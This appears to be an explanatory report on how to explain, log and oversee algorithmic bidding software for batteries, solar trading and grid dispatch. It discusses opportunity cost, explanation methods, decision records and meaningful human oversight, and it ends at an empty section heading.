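A learned model can be too complex to understand by reading it. A neural network computes its output using thousands or millions of numerical weights, and a single weight usually means nothing by itself. Even an optimiser that owns the code may therefore be unable to tell from it what rule the model follows. ACM describes a related problem, in which an algorithm built from several smaller ones can behave unexpectedly because its parts interact. A simpler model avoids this kind of opacity, and explanation methods can reduce it.

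When a provider keeps its bidding method secret, by contrast, the provider does know how the system decides, and the whole rule might fit on one page. Providers have good commercial reasons to keep it secret. In *It's been a bad few months for battery bidding algorithms*, an opinion piece for RenewEconomy, Declan Kelly puts the average 2024 earnings of a large Australian battery at A$150,000 per MW, or A$15 million for 100 MW, so even a slightly better bidding method is valuable. System operators have the same difficulty as battery owners. They often buy AI from technology companies, and in *Governing AI in Electricity Systems*, Niet, van Est and Veraart (2021) warn that operators may then make decisions with models they neither understand nor control.

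Explanation methods are little use to a customer who can't run the model. The customer needs disclosure, or at least an auditor who can examine the software under a confidentiality agreement. This is easiest to arrange before signing a contract with the provider. In its *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026), the Australian Energy Regulator suggests that companies vet a provider first, gain a comprehensive understanding of its product and make sure they can tailor the software to their own circumstances.

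Even a simple, public rule can produce a puzzling decision if it depends on forecast prices for later hours. Someone who knows that the battery sells in the most valuable hours still can't tell why it is idle at 18:00 unless they know what prices the software expected for 20:00 and 21:00. The software therefore has to save each forecast, because overwriting it with a new one erases the reason for the decision.

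The last source of opacity is interaction between bidders. ACM gives an example in which two algorithms compete to make the cheapest offer. Algorithm A undercuts algorithm B until B reaches its lowest permitted price. B then raises its price to just below the next offer, which keeps it in second place. A can now raise its price to just below B's, which brings the best price back within B's range, and the undercutting starts again. Each owner could explain all of its own orders, but explaining the whole pattern requires the full order book, which an exchange or a regulator has.

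The asset manager can narrow the problem down by asking whether the software's developer could explain the 15:07 trade. If the developer could but won't, she needs better contractual rights. If the developer would first have to see the afternoon's forecasts, she needs better logs. If the developer has all the relevant information and still can't explain the trade, the problem lies in the model itself.

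### Why a full battery may wait

The price is €120 per MWh and the fund's battery is full, but it stays idle. This looks wrong to an operator who is used to power stations, because a gas plant that spends €80 on fuel for each MWh should normally run at €120. The battery's owner has already paid for the stored electricity, so selling it at almost any price seems profitable.

But a MWh that the battery sells now is no longer available later. The value of the best alternative is called the opportunity cost, and it does for a battery roughly what fuel cost does for a gas plant. Suppose the battery can sell its energy either now, at €120, or in one later window, when the price will be €180 with probability p and €70 otherwise. Ignoring other costs, the expected price from waiting is:

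180p + 70(1 − p) = 70 + 110p

The battery should wait if 70 + 110p is more than 120, which means p must be above 50/110, or about 0.45. If p is 0.6, waiting is worth €136 per MWh, so the battery should not sell at €120. If p is 0.4, waiting is worth €114, so it should sell.

A correct decision to wait can still turn out badly. If p is 0.6, the later price will be €70 four times in ten, and the fund will then earn €50 per MWh less than if it had sold at once. One bad evening is therefore weak evidence against the software.

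The operator sees only a full battery, a high price and no output. A broken inverter would look the same, as would withholding, which means keeping electricity off the market to push up the price. A list of influential inputs, such as wind and temperature, would not distinguish these cases. The asset manager needs the forecast at that moment (€180 with a probability of 0.6, otherwise €70), the probability threshold for waiting (0.45), and confirmation that the battery was available and no other limit applied. If the forecast probability of €180 had been 0.3 and the software had still waited, it would have given up €120 for an expected €103. The manager should then ask for another reason, such as an obligation to hold energy in reserve. An investigator would also ask whether the owner had a contract that gained from a higher price.

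This explains the decision but doesn't show that 0.6 was a good forecast. To check that, she can collect all the occasions when the software gave a probability of about 0.6 and see whether the high price occurred in roughly 60% of them.

Withholding is a practical concern in California, where batteries' average offers to sell in 2024 were $230 per MWh above the day-ahead price and their average bids to buy were $81 below it. Yinjun-Wang and Udell (2026), in *Battery Bidding under Price Uncertainty in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, asked whether a battery too small to influence the price might also hold back. They modelled a four-hour battery (8 MW, 32 MWh). Such batteries mostly charge around midday, when solar power is plentiful, and sell in the evening, according to California ISO's *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025).

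The researchers generated price scenarios around the average 2024 prices at one location in California and calculated the most profitable offers for 16:00 to 22:00. One result was the value of an extra stored MWh:

| Energy stored at 16:00 | Price uncertainty as in 2024 | Price uncertainty 50% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 8 MWh | $68 | $85 |
| 16 MWh | $59 | $68 |
| 24 MWh | $51 | $53 |
| 32 MWh | $43 | $38 |

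With 8 MWh, the battery can run at full power for only one hour, so it saves its energy for the best prices. Greater price uncertainty makes waiting more attractive because a very high price becomes more likely. With 32 MWh, it has to sell in at least four of the six hours to empty itself, so it sells at lower prices too. An operator who sees two identical batteries behave differently at the same price should therefore compare how full they are before suspecting either owner.

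The calculation already produces the value in the table, so software of this kind could display it beside every offer. The calculation is also fast enough for daily use, because the software only has to consider prices that occur in the scenarios. If no scenario has a price between $121 and $124, for example, moving an offer from one to the other makes no difference. Limiting the prices in this way cut the solution time from hours to seconds. When Yinjun-Wang and Udell used a more risk-averse setting, the software split the battery's offers into layers, some at prices that most scenarios reached and others at prices reached only in rare spikes. A partial sale may therefore result from a risk setting that a person chose.

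The study shows that a battery with no power over the price can still hold back, but it doesn't show that Californian batteries did so for the same reason. The values in the table are far below the $230 gap, and the model enforces the battery's storage limits only on average across the scenarios. Another possible reason, which the study mentions but leaves out of its analysis, is that some batteries have to keep energy available under separate capacity contracts.

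The system operator can learn part of the explanation from the battery's bid. Guo (2024) contrasts bids made of price and quantity pairs with fixed schedules, which reveal little about a battery's willingness to trade at different prices. A schedule would show only that the fund's battery is due to be idle, while an offer at €136 shows the price at which it would start to sell. Market rules can prevent such an offer. In slides on PJM, a large electricity market in the eastern United States, the consultancy Brattle (2026) lists rules that exclude or suppress opportunity cost, and a lock that stops owners from raising an offer in the last 65 minutes. Owners may then physically hold energy back, which Brattle considers inefficient. Holding energy back also gives the operator less information about why the battery is idle.

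### Ways to explain a learned model

The most direct method is to use a model that people can read, such as a short list of weights or a small decision tree, so that the model is its own explanation. The rule "wait when 70 + 110p exceeds the current price" is readable, but p may come from a neural network that nobody can read. A model of this kind can also become too large to read, since few people can keep track of 200 weights.

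Feature attribution divides an existing model's output among its inputs. A popular version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns by cooperating. This version treats the inputs as the members of the group and the prediction as their earnings.

Suppose the optimiser's model predicts €130 for the hour from 20:00, compared with a usual €100. The increase comes from two pieces of news, less wind and a power station outage. With only the wind news, the model would predict €110, and with only the outage, €105. The wind news therefore adds €10 if it is counted first and €25 if it is counted after the outage, an average of €17.50. The outage adds €5 if it is counted first and €20 if it is counted second, an average of €12.50. The two averages add up to the €30 increase.

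The sum is exact, but the method has weaknesses. A model with 41 inputs has about 2.2 trillion combinations of them, so software usually has to estimate the shares or exploit the structure of the model. The software also needs a definition of "without the wind news". If it substitutes an average wind forecast and leaves the other weather inputs unchanged, it may run the model on weather that can't occur. Two similar forecasts may also split the credit, which makes each look unimportant.

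More seriously, Shapley values may explain a forecast without explaining the trade. Here they correctly explain the predicted €130 for 20:00, but the software moved the battery's 40 MWh because the price for 18:00 had fallen to €90. It would have made the same move without either piece of news, even if the predicted price for 20:00 had been the usual €100.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. In the 15:07 trade, the software would have left the energy where it was if the later price had been below €90, or if its minimum gain per MWh had been set above €40. The second explanation is more useful to the asset manager because she may be able to change that setting. Counterfactuals also show how close a decision was. If the battery waits at a forecast p of 0.6, p would have to drop by about 0.15 before the battery sold.

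Most decisions have many counterfactuals, meaning changes that would have led to a different decision, so somebody has to choose which to report, and a provider could choose a flattering one. The change may also be unrealistic. A useful explanation should use only conditions that could plausibly have occurred or settings a person can change.

A replay examines a single decision, unlike a back-test. The optimiser loads the version of the software that made the decision, enters the saved inputs and settings, and checks that the software produces the same order. If the software uses random numbers, the log must include those too. The optimiser can then change one input at a time to see how each change would have affected the order.

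Replay can also let an auditor test the software without receiving the model, which the provider may want to keep secret. The provider runs the software in front of the auditor, who chooses which decisions to replay and what to change. However, replay can't reproduce how other traders would have reacted to a different order, so any claim about what the battery would have earned is still an estimate.

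| Method | Its answer for the idle battery | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Readable rule | It waits when 70 + 110p exceeds €120 | Whether p was accurate |
| Feature attribution | Low wind added 0.12 to the usual p of 0.40, and high demand added 0.08 | Which change would have made it sell |
| Counterfactual | It would have sold at a p below 0.45 | How likely such a forecast was |
| Replay | The same version with the same inputs waits again | Whether waiting was sensible |

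The best way to start investigating a single disputed trade is to replay it with a few counterfactuals, because the results come from the software that made the decision. Attribution is more useful for finding patterns across thousands of decisions. It might show, for example, that a model that should respond to weather depends mainly on the day of the month, which would give its developers a reason to investigate.

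Some systems use a language model to describe a decision in ordinary sentences. The description may be fluent and still wrong, since the language model didn't make the trade. An overseer should check the description by replaying the decision.

### A solar-trading policy that people can partly read

Traders may worry that a readable model earns less. Abate, Zhang and colleagues built a partly readable model for solar producers in *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for intraday photovoltaic trading* (2025). These producers use the intraday market to correct their day-ahead sales as the forecast changes.

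The trading policy is the rule that turns the current situation into an action. It has 41 inputs, including the time of day, the season, the latest solar forecast, the best prices in the order book and recent price volatility. The policy multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, then a small neural network adds a correction. The output is a recommended quantity and a figure for how aggressively to price the order.

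The software learned the weights by trial and error in a simulated market. Under the usual reward, it tended to learn to do nothing, because income from imbalances that its trades had not caused could be large enough to obscure the effect of trading. The researchers therefore rewarded it only for improving on the result without trades. Someone who inspected the weights of an inactive policy might never have found the cause, which was the reward.

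The researchers evaluated the policy on data from two Danish and two Swedish price zones, scaled to a 10 MW solar plant. They trained it on earlier data, tested it on the next six months, and repeated this until they had covered 2023 and 2024. On average, the policy reduced the annual net cost of imbalances and intraday trading from €99,900 to €80,000, a saving of €19,900. Perfect knowledge of future prices and output would have saved €98,700.

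A much simpler rule, which traded every difference between the new forecast and the day-ahead sale regardless of price, saved more, at €29,400 on average. This was the highest average saving of any realistic strategy, and the rule was also among the easiest to explain. The researchers prefer their policy because the simple rule's results varied more and were poor when forecasts were consistently too high or too low. That may be a good reason for a cautious producer, although their comparison gives no figure for the extra variation.

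The learned policy is less readable than its description as "predominantly linear" suggests. The weighted sum accounts for 56% of the variance in its output, so someone who reads only the weights misses much of what drives the recommendations. When the plant trades, a separate optimisation applies the physical and market limits, so the final order can differ from the recommendation. In the policy's favour, the most important weights hardly changed when the researchers repeated the training.

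Even a readable weight can be misinterpreted. In eastern Denmark, the policy's largest weight is on an upward revision of the solar forecast, and it is positive. Abate and colleagues write that the policy responds by buying more. In their equations, however, a positive quantity is a sale, and a producer that expects more sun normally has more to sell. Either the description or the published sign is wrong. A firm can check this kind of discrepancy by raising the forecast in a replay and seeing whether the software buys or sells.

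The researchers didn't train an unrestricted neural network on the same data and compare the profits, so the study doesn't show how much profit, if any, is lost by keeping the system interpretable. Their conclusion that this kind of learning doesn't have to sacrifice interpretability is therefore plausible but untested. They also didn't test whether a supervisor who could see the weights would catch more mistakes.

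In the first half of 2024, the policy typically lost money in central Sweden compared with not trading. For a time, the best price to buy in the data was above the best price to sell, which never happened in the simulated market. Reading the weights would probably not have revealed this weakness.

### Learned dispatch, which an operator can check

Unlike a trader, a system operator that runs the dispatch has to find the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading a line or breaking another physical limit. This calculation, called optimal power flow, can be slow for a large network, especially if the operator wants to repeat it for thousands of combinations of weather, demand and equipment failures.

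A neural network can learn to approximate how much each power plant should produce, given the demand at each location and the plants available. Developers solve many examples with conventional software and train the network on the results. The trained network produces an answer almost immediately because it doesn't have to search for one.

An answer that is close on average can still be unusable. A city might need 150 MW, for example. A distant plant produces at €40 per MWh but can send only 100 MW over its line, and a plant in the city produces at €90 per MWh. The cheapest permitted dispatch takes 100 MW from the distant plant and 50 MW from the local one, and costs €8,500 per hour. A neural network might propose 103 MW and 46 MW. Both figures are close, but they would overload the line by 3 MW and leave the city 1 MW short.

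Developers can train the network with a penalty for every broken limit, which makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out. They can also let the network choose the output of most plants and calculate the rest from the physical equations, so that supply always matches demand. But a plant whose output is calculated this way may exceed its maximum. A further step can replace the network's proposal with the nearest dispatch that satisfies every limit. In the city, this is easy to do by capping the distant plant at 100 MW and raising the local one to 50 MW. In a real grid, changing one plant's output alters the flow on many lines, so the repair is itself an optimisation problem and uses up some of the time saved.

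Alternatively, conventional software can use the neural network's proposal as a starting point. The software still produces the final answer but gets there sooner. For some neural networks, mathematicians can also prove an upper bound on how badly the proposal could break a limit within a stated range of demand. Such proofs become difficult for large systems and don't apply outside that range.

The operator can check any proposed dispatch without knowing how the network found it. A standard power-flow simulation calculates the resulting flows and voltages, which is much easier than finding the cheapest dispatch. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how grid engineers already work in a similar way, exploring possible actions by hand and verifying them by simulation. The engineers also have to consider whether the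 grid would stay within its limits after losing a line or another component.

The operator has to finish checking a proposed action before what Mussi and colleagues call the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If a line will disconnect in ten minutes and a plant needs seven to respond, the operator has three minutes to simulate the proposal and, if the proposal fails, choose something else.

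A safe dispatch may still cost more than necessary. If the neural network proposed 80 MW from the distant plant and 70 MW from the local one, the simulation would find no violation, but the dispatch would cost €9,500 per hour instead of €8,500. The operator can detect the extra €1,000 by running the conventional calculation afterwards on a sample of cases, or by calculating a lower bound on the cost. If the dispatch also sets prices, the operator has to check those separately, because a neural network that predicts only production levels gives no prices. All these checks rely on an accurate description of the grid. If the data lists a line's limit as 100 MW when it is really 90 MW, an unsafe dispatch can pass.

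### Does good testing make explanation unnecessary?

One could argue that the same approach should work for trading, because a test measures what the software does, while an explanation may be convincing without being accurate. The solar policy supports this argument. Its weights were open to inspection, but testing it with unusual order-book prices would have been a better way to find the weakness that appeared in Sweden.

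The argument is largely right for learned dispatch, because the operator can check each answer against known limits before using it. But nobody can check at 18:00 whether it is right to wait until 20:00 to trade, because that depends on a price that doesn't exist yet. The optimiser can only test the software on other days and hope they were similar enough. ACM's study also cites a warning from the Dutch financial regulator that focusing on testing may draw attention away from explanation, which would leave supervisors without an important source of insight.

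Tests also can't explain a particular trade. A strategy that was profitable on 95% of past days may still have acted on a faulty forecast at 15:07. The optimiser needs to know whether to repair the forecast, a setting or the model, and it can't work that out from average profit. A company legally required to explain its algorithms can't do so with test results alone.

Explanations can in turn improve the tests. Once the asset manager knows that the battery waits when p is above 0.45, she can ask how often the forecast was wrong near that value and what the software does if the forecast stops arriving. Without the explanation, she might test a hundred ordinary evenings and never think of either question.

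How much explanation the person overseeing the system needs depends on what else she can check. A readable log may be enough for a small execution algorithm with strict price and quantity limits. She needs much more if a learned model controls the whole battery and regularly gives up certain income for uncertain income.

### The minimum record

In ACM's survey, 10 of 15 companies stored their order history, and almost all kept records of changes, tests, limits and the employees responsible. These records are useful, but an order history contains nothing about an evening when the battery sent no order. The log therefore has to cover decisions, including decisions to do nothing.

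Australia offers a good model for such a log. A company there that changes a bid must give the market operator a "brief, verifiable and specific reason", as AER's *Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guidelines* (2024) explains. Autobidders now make the vast majority of such changes for batteries and renewable plants, so software has to produce most of the reasons. "Probability of €180 rose from 40% to 60% at 17:25" is a better reason than "Optimisation update" because a regulator can verify it and, in the battery's case, it explains why the software switched from selling to waiting.

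In its 2026 bulletin, AER suggests that the record include the instructions behind an automated bid, the triggers and their thresholds, and any standing instructions to a provider. It would accept automatic logs if they capture each decision's inputs, logic and outputs. These suggestions are not binding until AER amends its guideline, which it had to review by 30 September 2026.

"Decision logic" is easy to record for a written rule. For a learned model, a score such as 0.83 would hardly qualify, because it doesn't say what the model compared. The company should then keep the exact version of the model so that it can replay the decision, and record the alternatives and their estimated values wherever the software calculates them. For the idle battery, an adequate record could look like this:

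| What to record | Entry for the idle battery |
|---|---|
| Time, software version and objective | 18:00, version 4.2, maximise expected revenue |
| State of the battery | 200 MWh stored, 100 MW available, no fault |
| Inputs, with the time each arrived | Current price €120; 17:25 forecast of €180 with probability 0.6, otherwise €70 |
| Limits and standing instructions | No energy reserved, and who last changed this setting |
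| Alternatives and their estimated values | Sell now for €120, or wait for an expected €136 |
| Trigger and threshold | Wait if the probability is above 0.45 |
| Output | No sale, next decision at 18:05 |

The amount of data is manageable. A system that makes a decision about a battery every five minutes makes 288 a day, or about 105,000 a year. The forecasts used for these decisions may take up more space, but the company can store each forecast once and refer to it in the record of every decision that used it.

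The provider, rather than the fund, can keep the model, the optimiser and the logs, as long as the contract lets the fund or its auditor obtain an explanation and a replay. To test this arrangement, the asset manager could pick a few decisions at random each month, including some on which the battery did nothing, and ask for a replay. If a replay produces a different decision, either the record is incomplete or somebody has changed the software without saying so.

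## Dividing decisions between people and software

The asset manager learns from a replay why the software bought back 40 MWh, but only after the trade is done. Whether anyone could have prevented it at 15:07 depends on which decisions the optimiser had left to a person. The trader on shift may have approved the order, or may have been watching and able to cancel it. She may also have had no part in it, because the order was within limits the optimiser had set weeks before.

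### Three arrangements and how to choose between them

Under approval, the software proposes an action that goes ahead only if a person agrees. Under supervision, the software acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under advance limits, a person sets goals and limits beforehand, and the software acts within them without anyone watching each action. Approval is often called having a human "in the loop", and supervision having one "on the loop".

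*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) cites a finer scale, the five grades used in public transport, which runs from manual operation without automatic protection to unattended operation. For a trading desk, the main difference is whether the person has to be available before every action, throughout trading, or only when somebody sets the limits.

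One system can use all three arrangements, so the optimiser should choose separately for each kind of decision. Four questions settle most cases:

1. How much time does a person have? Grid engineers work out the last time to decide, and a trading firm can do the same for an order. If the firm can't properly review all the decisions that arrive together before then, approval is impossible.
2. Can anyone undo the action, and at what cost? A trader can't cancel a completed trade, but she can usually trade in the opposite direction at the current price. Energy that the battery has already discharged is gone for the evening.
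3. How much harm could the software do before a person stops it? Suppose it can trade 10 MWh a minute, a price limit keeps the loss to €50 per MWh, and a supervisor needs six minutes to notice a problem and react. The firm could then lose up to 6 × 10 × €50, or €3,000.
4. Does the person know anything that the software doesn't? A trader may know that a technician will disconnect the battery at 19:00. If she can enter this as a setting, she doesn't need to approve each order.

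Human approval suits decisions that are rare, hard to undo and dependent on knowledge that is difficult to enter into the software. Supervision works when single actions are small and errors build up slowly enough for a person to notice. Limits set in advance are the only option when the software acts faster than a person can react. If an action is fast, irreversible and potentially very harmful, the firm must either tighten the limits until it can bear the worst case or bar the software from taking that action.

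For the battery, the answers might look like this:

| Decision | Time for review | Undoing it | What a person may know | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebid every five minutes | Seconds | The next bid replaces it, but discharged energy is gone | Usually nothing extra | Advance limits |
| Buy back 40 MWh intraday | Minutes | Trade back at the current price | A repair that nobody has entered yet | Supervision, with approval above a set size |
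| Put a retrained model into use | Days | Return to the old version, but its trades stand | Whether the training data included unusual months | Approval |
| Resume trading after a fault | Minutes to hours | Costly if the battery can't deliver | What the technician found | Approval |

Railways face the same choice when delays force them to reschedule trains. Mussi and colleagues describe two approaches. In one, the system detects a problem, decides and acts, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains take priority. In the other, a person and an AI assistant consider possible schedules together and check each other's suggestions. The railways are still exploring both.

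### The time budget for approving bids

Suppose an optimiser runs 20 batteries in a market with five-minute dispatch, and its autobidder submits a new bid for each battery in every interval. A day has 288 intervals, so the software submits 5,760 bids a day. Spending 30 seconds reviewing each bid would take traders 48 person-hours a day.

Thirty seconds is barely enough to read the quantities and prices, see how full the battery is and look at the forecast. Even at that pace, reviewing the optimiser's output would keep two people busy around the clock, which means six eight-hour shifts a day before allowing for breaks.

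The deadline makes this worse. All 20 bids arrive together and take one person ten minutes to review, but the next 20 arrive after five. Two reviewers would finish just as the interval ended, by which time the information behind the bids would be out of date. Reviewing them all within one minute would require ten people.

A firm with one trader on shift will therefore get 15 seconds of attention per bid at best, and probably much less. Suppose that one bid in 1,000 is faulty. Even a reviewer who takes the full 30 seconds per bid sees only 960 bids in eight hours, and approving is the right decision for all but about one of them. If she misses the faulty bid, she may never find out, and then she will see no bad result from approving bids without looking.

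In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog, borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people formally make but that a system's recommendation largely determines. Its example is a risk-assessment tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations presume that the system is making the decisions. This would mean designing the optimiser's limits as if nobody were approving its bids.

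Selective review is more realistic. If the software flags 1% of the bids, a trader can spend five minutes on each of the 58 and finish in 4.8 hours. Checking another 20 bids at random, to look for faults the flagging rule may miss, would take an hour and 40 minutes, which still fits into one shift. Most of these reviews will come too late for the interval the bid covers, so the firm also has to choose a default for flagged bids, such as keeping the previous bid.

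### Decisions that people can still review

The decisions behind the bids come up far less often. The optimiser could spend 15 minutes a week on the limits of each battery, or five hours for all 20, and two working days a month on a retrained model. The total is about 38 hours a month, less time than it takes to approve one day's bids.

The objective deserves the most attention because it affects every bid. An objective such as "maximise expected revenue" leaves out battery wear and the asset manager's wish to keep more energy in reserve on winter evenings. Reading single bids is a poor way to find such omissions, because each bid may make sense for the stated objective even when that objective is wrong.

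Risk limits determine how much the firm can lose if the software is wrong. They cover the size of a position, the range of prices allowed and the amount of energy to hold back. A person has to choose them, since the right limit depends on how much loss the firm and its customers can bear.

Retraining can change the software's behaviour without anyone editing a rule. A model retrained on data from a calm summer may underestimate how often prices spike in winter. A person with the authority to reject the new version should therefore compare it with the old one before it trades.

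A person is most likely to have extra information in exceptional conditions, such as a suspended market, missing data, a damaged battery or prices outside the range in the training data. But the optimiser shouldn't assume that the software will hand over to a person. EDPS warns that a system may not detect the limits of its abilities, and that even one that detects high uncertainty may carry on unless someone has built in a way to hand over. A simple rule outside the model is safer, such as one that calls a trader whenever the latest forecast is more than ten minutes old.

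### What makes oversight meaningful

Giving a person these decisions doesn't yet make her oversight effective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the aim of reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do so. They arrive at four conditions, each of them necessary:

- Causal power is the power to make a sufficient difference to the relevant part of the world.
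- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the available interventions and their effects.
- Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through with it.
- Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role, in this case wanting to reduce the risk.

For a trader who supervises an autobidder, the conditions translate into practical requirements:

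| Condition | What she needs | How she could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A control that cancels or replaces a bid in time | The button only sends a request to the software provider |
| Epistemic access | The battery's state, the forecast, the reason for the bid and the effect of cancelling it | Her screen shows only the bid and the day's revenue |
| Self-control | Enough attention and freedom to act on her own judgement | She has watched an uneventful screen for ten hours |
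| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce risk even when this costs revenue | Her bonus depends only on revenue |

The faulty button is a "pseudo-option", Sterz and colleagues' term for a choice that only seems to influence the system. The bonus creates a role conflict, because the same person has to make money with the software and restrain it. ACM prefers that someone in an independent role approve or oversee algorithms, which addresses this conflict.

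On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so a trader without a working stop control is not responsible for failing to stop the autobidder, even if her job description says she is. Most of the four conditions have a counterpart in Article 14 of the AI Act, although that article probably doesn't apply to her software.

Some evidence suggests that people experience responsibility in this way. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This suggests that a trader whose approval changes nothing may stop feeling that the bids are hers. The finding concerns what people felt, so it doesn't show that a real choice would have prevented more crashes.

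Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. They also base their conditions on argument rather than on tests of real oversight. The table can therefore help identify why a trader's oversight might fail, but it can't show that the oversight will work.

A second account comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a person's presence is not enough for control, since that person may only be pressing a button when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

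Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that its behaviour would change if they did. One example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but had learned to look for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photos. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An autobidder could make a similar mistake by learning that prices peak at 20:00, when the real cause is high demand with little wind. It would do well on most evenings, but on a public holiday with no peak it would still hold energy back for one. The optimiser can look for this by replaying a decision with the same clock time and different demand.

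The autobidder must also respond to people's reasons. If the asset manager decides to keep 50 MWh in reserve and the autobidder doesn't change its bids, it fails the tracking condition, however profitable the bids are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify whose reasons count, only that the reasons must be human and relevant. The fund may want revenue while the system operator wants a battery that reliably follows dispatch instructions. Someone has to decide which reason prevails and record that decision before anyone can judge whether the software follows it.

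Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Suppose the provider's developer knows that the autobidder performs badly when prices are negative, but assumes that the traders will deal with it. The trader accepts responsibility for the bids but believes that the software can handle negative prices. Neither meets both requirements. The provider could fix this by showing the traders where the software has failed.

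A person can control an action without being close to it in time or space. The optimiser could therefore meet both conditions under limits set in advance, even with nobody at the desk at 15:07, if the person who set the limits understood the software and accepted responsibility for its trades. This is a better reason for advance limits than convenience, but it demands a lot of the person who sets them.

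The two accounts disagree about a firm that uses its autobidder to manipulate prices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that the software is under meaningful human control because it does what the responsible people want. They accept that a controlled system can pursue bad goals. Sterz and colleagues would say that a trader who shares the firm's aim lacks fitting intentions, so her oversight is ineffective. An investigator assigning blame needs the tracing condition, while a firm that wants to prevent harm also has to consider its traders' incentives.

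### What studies of grid operators have found

TenneT, the Dutch system operator, was one of the first to introduce an AI-based decision aid in a grid control room. The tool, GridOptions, predicts congestion (power flows that would exceed what the lines can carry) up to 24 hours ahead and suggests ways to prevent it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-Abadi et al., 2025) classifies it as "AI-assisted full human control". The operators make every decision and carry it out themselves. GridOptions offers several plans with evidence for and against each, so an operator has to compare them instead of accepting or rejecting one answer.

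Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room, and the researchers recorded whether they completed each one alone, with help or not at all. The average score was 90 out of 100. Four operators made no mistakes, two needed help only with the last tasks, and two asked for help more often, but nobody failed a task. Trust and acceptance were lower, at 69.2 out of 100.

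Three of the eight then used the tool more freely. They rated its usability at 91.7 and their workload at 0. These ratings are weak evidence, because the researchers had picked two of the three for their excellent performance and the test put nobody under stress. Several of the researchers also work for TenneT.

The more serious gap, which Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, is that the tool never gave poor advice during the test. The study shows that operators can use GridOptions, but not whether they would notice its mistakes. Operators sometimes skipped the final step of opening a drawing of the substation to see the exact switching actions. The researchers thought this was because the operators already knew the actions from experience. Over-reliance on the tool could also explain it, and only a test with a planted error would show which explanation is right.

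Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, listened to TenneT operators think aloud as they worked. Over two sessions, they found that forecasts become more certain as real time approaches, while time pressure increases. They therefore propose a different division of work for each period:

- A day ahead, the software presents several forecasts of congestion. The operator picks forecasts that differ, has the software test each plan against the others, and may decide to wait.
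- During the day, the operator fixes part of a plan, such as the layout of one substation, and has the software optimise the rest. Together they build up a series of steps to take as conditions change.
- In real time, the operator restricts the software's search to one region and to a few minutes of calculation, then chooses a plan from the results.

This is a design proposal, and the researchers haven't measured whether it leads to better decisions. But it shows that a person can guide software under time pressure without checking each calculation. Human control also has drawbacks. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis based on work at TenneT, describes operators who piece together information from many separate tools, have less and less time to optimise, and have to accept less favourable outcomes.

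Better tests may come from AI4REALNET, an EU research project that includes TenneT. The project has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The tests simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures and include procedures for measuring operators' trust and workload.

### Automation bias

The TenneT study included no bad advice, so evidence on automation bias has to come from elsewhere. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, cites classic flight-simulator studies with error rates of around 55%, even though the pilots had the information to catch the error. This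 figure is second-hand, and the article doesn't describe the studies' designs.

Other research suggests that automation bias is a smaller problem. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the counts are approximate. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. In all four studies that found no automation bias, experts did tasks that matched their work. The few studies that found bias under such conditions found much weaker evidence of it.

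A trader's expertise and stake in the result should protect her somewhat from automation bias. But the survey also notes that most of the studies that found this bias involved predictions, which are harder to check. A bid depends on a prediction of later prices. It would be unwise to rely on expertise alone, because the radiologists were also experts at their usual kind of task, and wrong suggestions still misled them.

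Automation bias is partly a reasonable response to good software. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system is nearly always right, it makes sense for people to turn their attention to other work. If nothing goes wrong for some time, they may develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Telling traders to concentrate harder does little to prevent this.

Training can help if it includes mistakes by the software, so that traders learn to recognise them. Having people form their own judgement before they see the software's answer also partly counters the bias, although people like such systems less. This method is far too slow for 5,760 bids, but it suits rarer decisions. For example, a risk manager could write down her own limit before opening the software's recommendation.

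A trader may also see an error and not correct it. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Requiring a report after every override, but never after an approval, can also give traders a reason to approve. The optimiser could also ask for brief reasons for a random sample of approvals.

### When intervention makes the result worse

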